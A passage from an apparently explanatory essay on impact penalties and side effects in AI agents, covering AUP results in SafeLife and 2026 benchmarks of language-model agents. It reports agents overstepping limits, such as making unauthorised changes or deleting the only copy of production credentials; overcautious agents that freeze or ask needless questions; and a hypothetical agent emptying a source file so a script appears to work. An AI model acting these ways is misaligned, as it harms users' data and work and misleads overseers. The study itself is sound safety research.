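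Turner and colleagues then varied the final λ on the simple pattern-creation task. Their side-effect score uses a different scale from the 2019 one, and disturbing one green pattern adds about 4 to the score. The last column divides the side-effect score by the reward.

| Final λ | Task reward | Side effects | Side effects per 10 points of reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 31.4 | 4.25 | 1.4 |
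| 0.1 | 30.9 | 2.19 | 0.7 |
| 0.5 | 12.1 | 0.99 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 0.34 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | – |

Above λ = 0.1, the agent caused fewer side effects mainly because it did less. Damage per point of reward was slightly higher at 0.5 than at 0.1, and higher again at 1. By λ = 5, the agent was completely paralysed. The sweep included no values between 0 and 0.1, so it doesn't show how low λ can go before the benefit disappears.

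The benefit at λ = 0.1 is also less certain than the table suggests. Side effects fell by 48% in the sweep but by 72% in the main comparison, which used the same type of task and the same final λ. The two used different sets of random levels, and Turner and colleagues' additional data suggest that AUP's results depend on which levels it gets.

In most of these experiments, Turner and colleagues tested agents on the same levels they had trained on. When every episode took place in a new level, the standard AUP agent earned 26.1 points, compared with 32.1 without a penalty, and reduced side effects by only 22%. Compressing each view into 16 numbers instead of one brought the reward back to 32.0, with about the same reduction in side effects. That reduction was less than half as large as in the eight-level sweep.

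### Which settings failed to carry over

A penalty weight λ chosen from gridworld results would have been too high for SafeLife. *Conservative Agency* used a default of 0.67, and its agents kept finishing the task until λ passed 1. In SafeLife, λ = 0.5 already reduced the reward by 61%, so 0.67 would probably have reduced it further.

This isn't surprising, because λ has different units in the two experiments. The gridworld version divided the penalty by the total auxiliary value available after a no-op, whereas the SafeLife version only averaged the changes over the auxiliary goals. The task rewards also differed, with 1 point for finishing a gridworld and around 30 per episode in simple pattern creation. The SafeLife formula also lacks the known upper limit for λ that the gridworld formula gave the designer.

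The penalty coefficient λ differed greatly even between versions of AUP with different auxiliary goals. Turner and colleagues tested one version whose auxiliary reward was a random weighted sum of the pixels in a shrunken image of the game. They list its λ as 0.001, a hundredth of the standard version's final value.

The best number of auxiliary goals didn't carry over either. In the Options gridworld, the agent needed about five for good results, and adding goals reduced side effects without hurting task performance. In SafeLife, adding goals made results worse.

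| Auxiliary goals | Task reward | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.9 | 2.19 |
| 2 | 29.6 | 2.42 |
| 4 | 9.6 | 3.77 |
| 8 | 0.2 | 1.27 |

With four goals, the agent lost more than two thirds of its reward and still caused nearly as much damage as the unpenalised agent. This surprised Turner and colleagues, who had no explanation for it.

The SafeLife result isn't a good test of whether a variety of goals helps, because all of these agents' auxiliary rewards came from an encoder that compresses each view into one number. As Turner and colleagues describe the method, the additional goals would have been the same as the first, differing at most by a constant factor. In the gridworlds, each goal assigned its own random rewards to the states. Extra copies of one goal shouldn't by themselves change an average so much, so the SafeLife result might reflect errors in learning several sets of auxiliary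 values.

### Side effects in language-model agents

SafeLife agents are small networks that learn a single game from scratch. Language-model agents start with broad knowledge of what people usually want and can ask questions, yet recent tests show that they still make changes nobody asked for. Their knowledge and ability to ask may therefore not be enough to replace an explicit impact penalty. The researchers added no novelty bonus or impact penalty to the agents in the benchmarks below.

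*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a benchmark of 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. For each task, the benchmark lists the changes the user has authorised, and a program compares them with what the agent did. In one task, the user asks for a reply to a customer's complaint. Four of the 11 models sent the reply but also commented on a related internal ticket.

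Across all the models, 15.2% of runs included an unauthorised change, as did 12.8% of the runs that counted as successful. Ambiguous requests caused many of these changes. The models' instructions told them to ask when a request was ambiguous, for example if two emails fitted the description of the one to forward, but they made a change without asking in 38.8% of such runs. On clear requests, 4.1% of successful runs included an unauthorised change. The benchmark counts breaches of permission whether or not they cause harm, so it includes both an unnecessary internal comment and a message to the wrong customer.

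Coding agents can do more lasting damage. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested four agent products on 500 harmless tasks, in about 7,500 runs. In one task, the agent has to tidy a folder containing some rubbish and the only copy of a set of production credentials. In the paper's illustrated example, three of the four products deleted the credentials.

The software around the model made a large difference. In three products with permissive settings, agents took actions outside the task's scope in 5.4% to 27.7% of runs, depending on the model. In the fourth, which asks before continuing, they did so in 0.2% to 4.5% of runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate ranged from 1.1% to 27.7% across the products. A designer therefore can't measure a model's side effects in one product and assume the same rate in another, for much the same reason that a λ from one version of SafeLife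 may fail in the next.

The wording of the task also mattered. On paired tasks in Claude Code, the rate was 0% when the prompt specified what the agent was allowed to touch and 17.1% when it didn't. Specifying the limits works, but designers can only specify limits they have thought of.

Severe overreach isn't typical. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) continued real coding sessions with three recent models. Average overreach was low, and it depended more on the situation than on the model.

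### The cost of caution

Language-model agents face the same trade-off as SafeLife agents only if reducing their side effects also reduces the useful work they do. High rates of side effects alone don't show this. *Task Success Is Not Enough* provides some evidence of the trade-off from an experiment that changed only the instructions. One rule required the model to ask before sending anything outside the organisation or changing anything the user hadn't named. Another required it to list all its intended changes before making them.

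The experiment used 115 tasks, 45 ambiguous and 70 clear. The benchmark automatically counts the goal as met on ambiguous tasks, so the overall success rates hide some of the loss in performance. The last column below excludes those 45 tasks from the published totals.

| Model | Rule | Runs with unauthorised changes | Success on clear tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | None | 18.3% | 93% |
| | Ask first | 5.2% | 66% |
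| | List changes | 13.0% | 86% |
| Kimi K2.5 | None | 25.2% | 90% |
| | Ask first | 12.2% | 67% |
| | List changes | 20.0% | 79% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | None | 24.3% | 96% |
| | Ask first | 7.0% | 74% |
| | List changes | 13.0% | 93% |

Asking first reduced unauthorised changes by 52% to 71%. It also lowered overall success by 13 to 17 points, and success on clear tasks by 21 to 27 points. Listing changes lowered success less but usually prevented fewer unauthorised changes, and its effect on them was statistically clear only for Qwen. As in SafeLife, the loss in performance depended on the method as well as on how cautious the agent became.

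This is milder than SafeLife's paralysis. The benchmark stops when the agent asks a question, so a sensible request for confirmation counts as a failure if the task was clear. A real user could say yes and let the agent continue. The interruption might be trivial for one email but intolerable for a job with hundreds of steps.

Only some comparisons between models suggest a trade-off between avoiding unauthorised changes and being useful. Gemini 3.1 Pro made unauthorised changes in 5.5% of runs, the lowest rate of any model, but it asked needless questions on 17.3% of clear tasks, the highest rate. Gemini 3 Flash made unauthorised changes in 12.4% of runs and asked needless questions on only 2.6% of clear tasks. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 had nearly the same success rate, about 88%, yet made unauthorised changes in 23.9% and 7.5% of runs respectively. An agent can therefore be much less safe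 than another without being more useful, and making it safer need not reduce its performance.

Training with a penalty can also reduce harm without making a language model passive. *RLVP* describes training a 4-billion-parameter model in a real command line, with rewards for success, penalties for specific destructive commands and no novelty bonus.

| | Outcome reward only | Outcome reward and penalty |
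|---|---|---|
| Task success | 12.2% | 9.7% |
| Violations per episode | 3.71 | 0.66 |
| Productive actions per episode | About 4 | About 13 |

The penalised model was more active than the other one, so it didn't reduce violations by doing less. The reward for success seems to have kept it from becoming paralysed, as the workable-range model would predict.

However, success was so low in both columns that we can't learn much from the comparison about how far the penalty would reduce a competent agent's success. The 2.5-point difference was within the variation between runs. The penalty also covered a list of recognisable bad commands, whereas an impact penalty is supposed to catch harms that nobody listed. Someone writing such a list would easily think of deleting a database, but would be much less likely to foresee an agent emptying a source file so that a script appears to work correctly.

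### Methods that adapt and habits that don't

A method can carry over by finding a new coefficient in each environment. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) used the conformal update to set the coefficient of an AUP-style penalty, which kept ethical violations near a chosen target in text-based adventure games.

A trained agent's caution is harder to transfer to a new setting. In *Small agents should know what their tools do*, Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) trained small language models on examples of good behaviour, including asking for confirmation before deleting something or sending an email. They used no novelty bonus or impact penalty. The training tools belonged to an office assistant, and one of the tests used an online shop whose tools the models had never seen.

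Competence carried over reasonably well. For one 4-billion-parameter model, task success in the shop rose from 74% to 83%. The habit of asking first carried over only partly. Kovalenko and Redchych conclude that the model had learned to ask before using tools with particular names, rather than tools with irreversible effects. Adding labels that described each tool's effects helped only a little.

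The same training method might work in the shop if the designer supplied new examples from it. But a model that always asks before deleting a calendar event may still cancel an order without asking. A test of the office assistant wouldn't reveal this, just as testing an AUP agent on its eight training levels overstates how careful it will be on a new level.

### How much novelty is too much?

The evidence on novelty comes from separate experiments, none of which included an impact penalty. In *ExTra*, Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter language model on mathematics problems. Only correct answers earned a bonus, which depended on how different each was from other answers to the same problem. The table shows average results on six benchmarks.

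| β | Accuracy with one attempt | At least one correct in 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48.0% | 65.2% |
| 0.5 | 48.2% | 68.2% |
| 1 | 52.0% | 73.2% |
| 5 | 41.6% | 60.9% |

A moderate bonus helped, but at β = 5 the model did worse than with no bonus, possibly because of how the bonus combines with the reward for correctness. The model produces six answers at a time, and the training algorithm measures each answer's correctness reward relative to the group. If five of the six are correct, each correct answer gets only about 0.4 for being correct. At β = 5, a novelty score of less than 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, adds as much. The training can then favour unusual solutions over reliable ones, even though only correct answers earn the bonus.

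The pattern resembles results from the MysteryPath maze, where agents did well at β = 0.03 and failed completely at 0.1. In both cases, too large a novelty bonus distracted agents from the task. But the best values differed by a factor of more than 30, and each only has meaning in the units of its own experiment.

Hu and colleagues' model keeps only its six most recent correct answers to each problem in memory. An old approach can therefore become novel again, so the bonus doesn't fade as one based on a lifelong count would, and it stayed active throughout training. The experiment shows that β can be too high, but it doesn't test what happens to a language model once the bonus fades.

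Rewarding only correct answers is mostly a safeguard against recklessness in mathematics, because a strange proof doesn't break anything. In a coding task, the same rule would also reward a new and destructive way of passing the tests.

Dupty, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents*, avoid rewarding novelty directly because they worry that a strong incentive would produce varied but irrelevant behaviour. Their agents work in text-based household and shopping environments, and receive a penalty equal to a fortieth of the reward for success whenever an observation repeats within an episode. This penalty reduced repeated and invalid actions and raised success.

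Nobody appears to have combined this charge with an impact penalty, but the workable-range model suggests what it would do. Doing nothing usually produces the same observation again, so the no-op would no longer be free. If the charge is c, acting beats waiting when

λ < (v + c)/d

where v is the action's task value and d is its impact. With a success reward of 1, c is 0.025. For the useful action in the running example, the break-even coefficient would rise only from 1 to 1.025 once the agent knew what the action was worth. Before that, with v = 0, it would rise from 0 to 0.025, so the charge could prevent an early freeze only if λ started very low.

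This incentive is episodic, so it wouldn't fade over training. But it would penalise an agent for rereading a file before changing it, which a careful agent should do.
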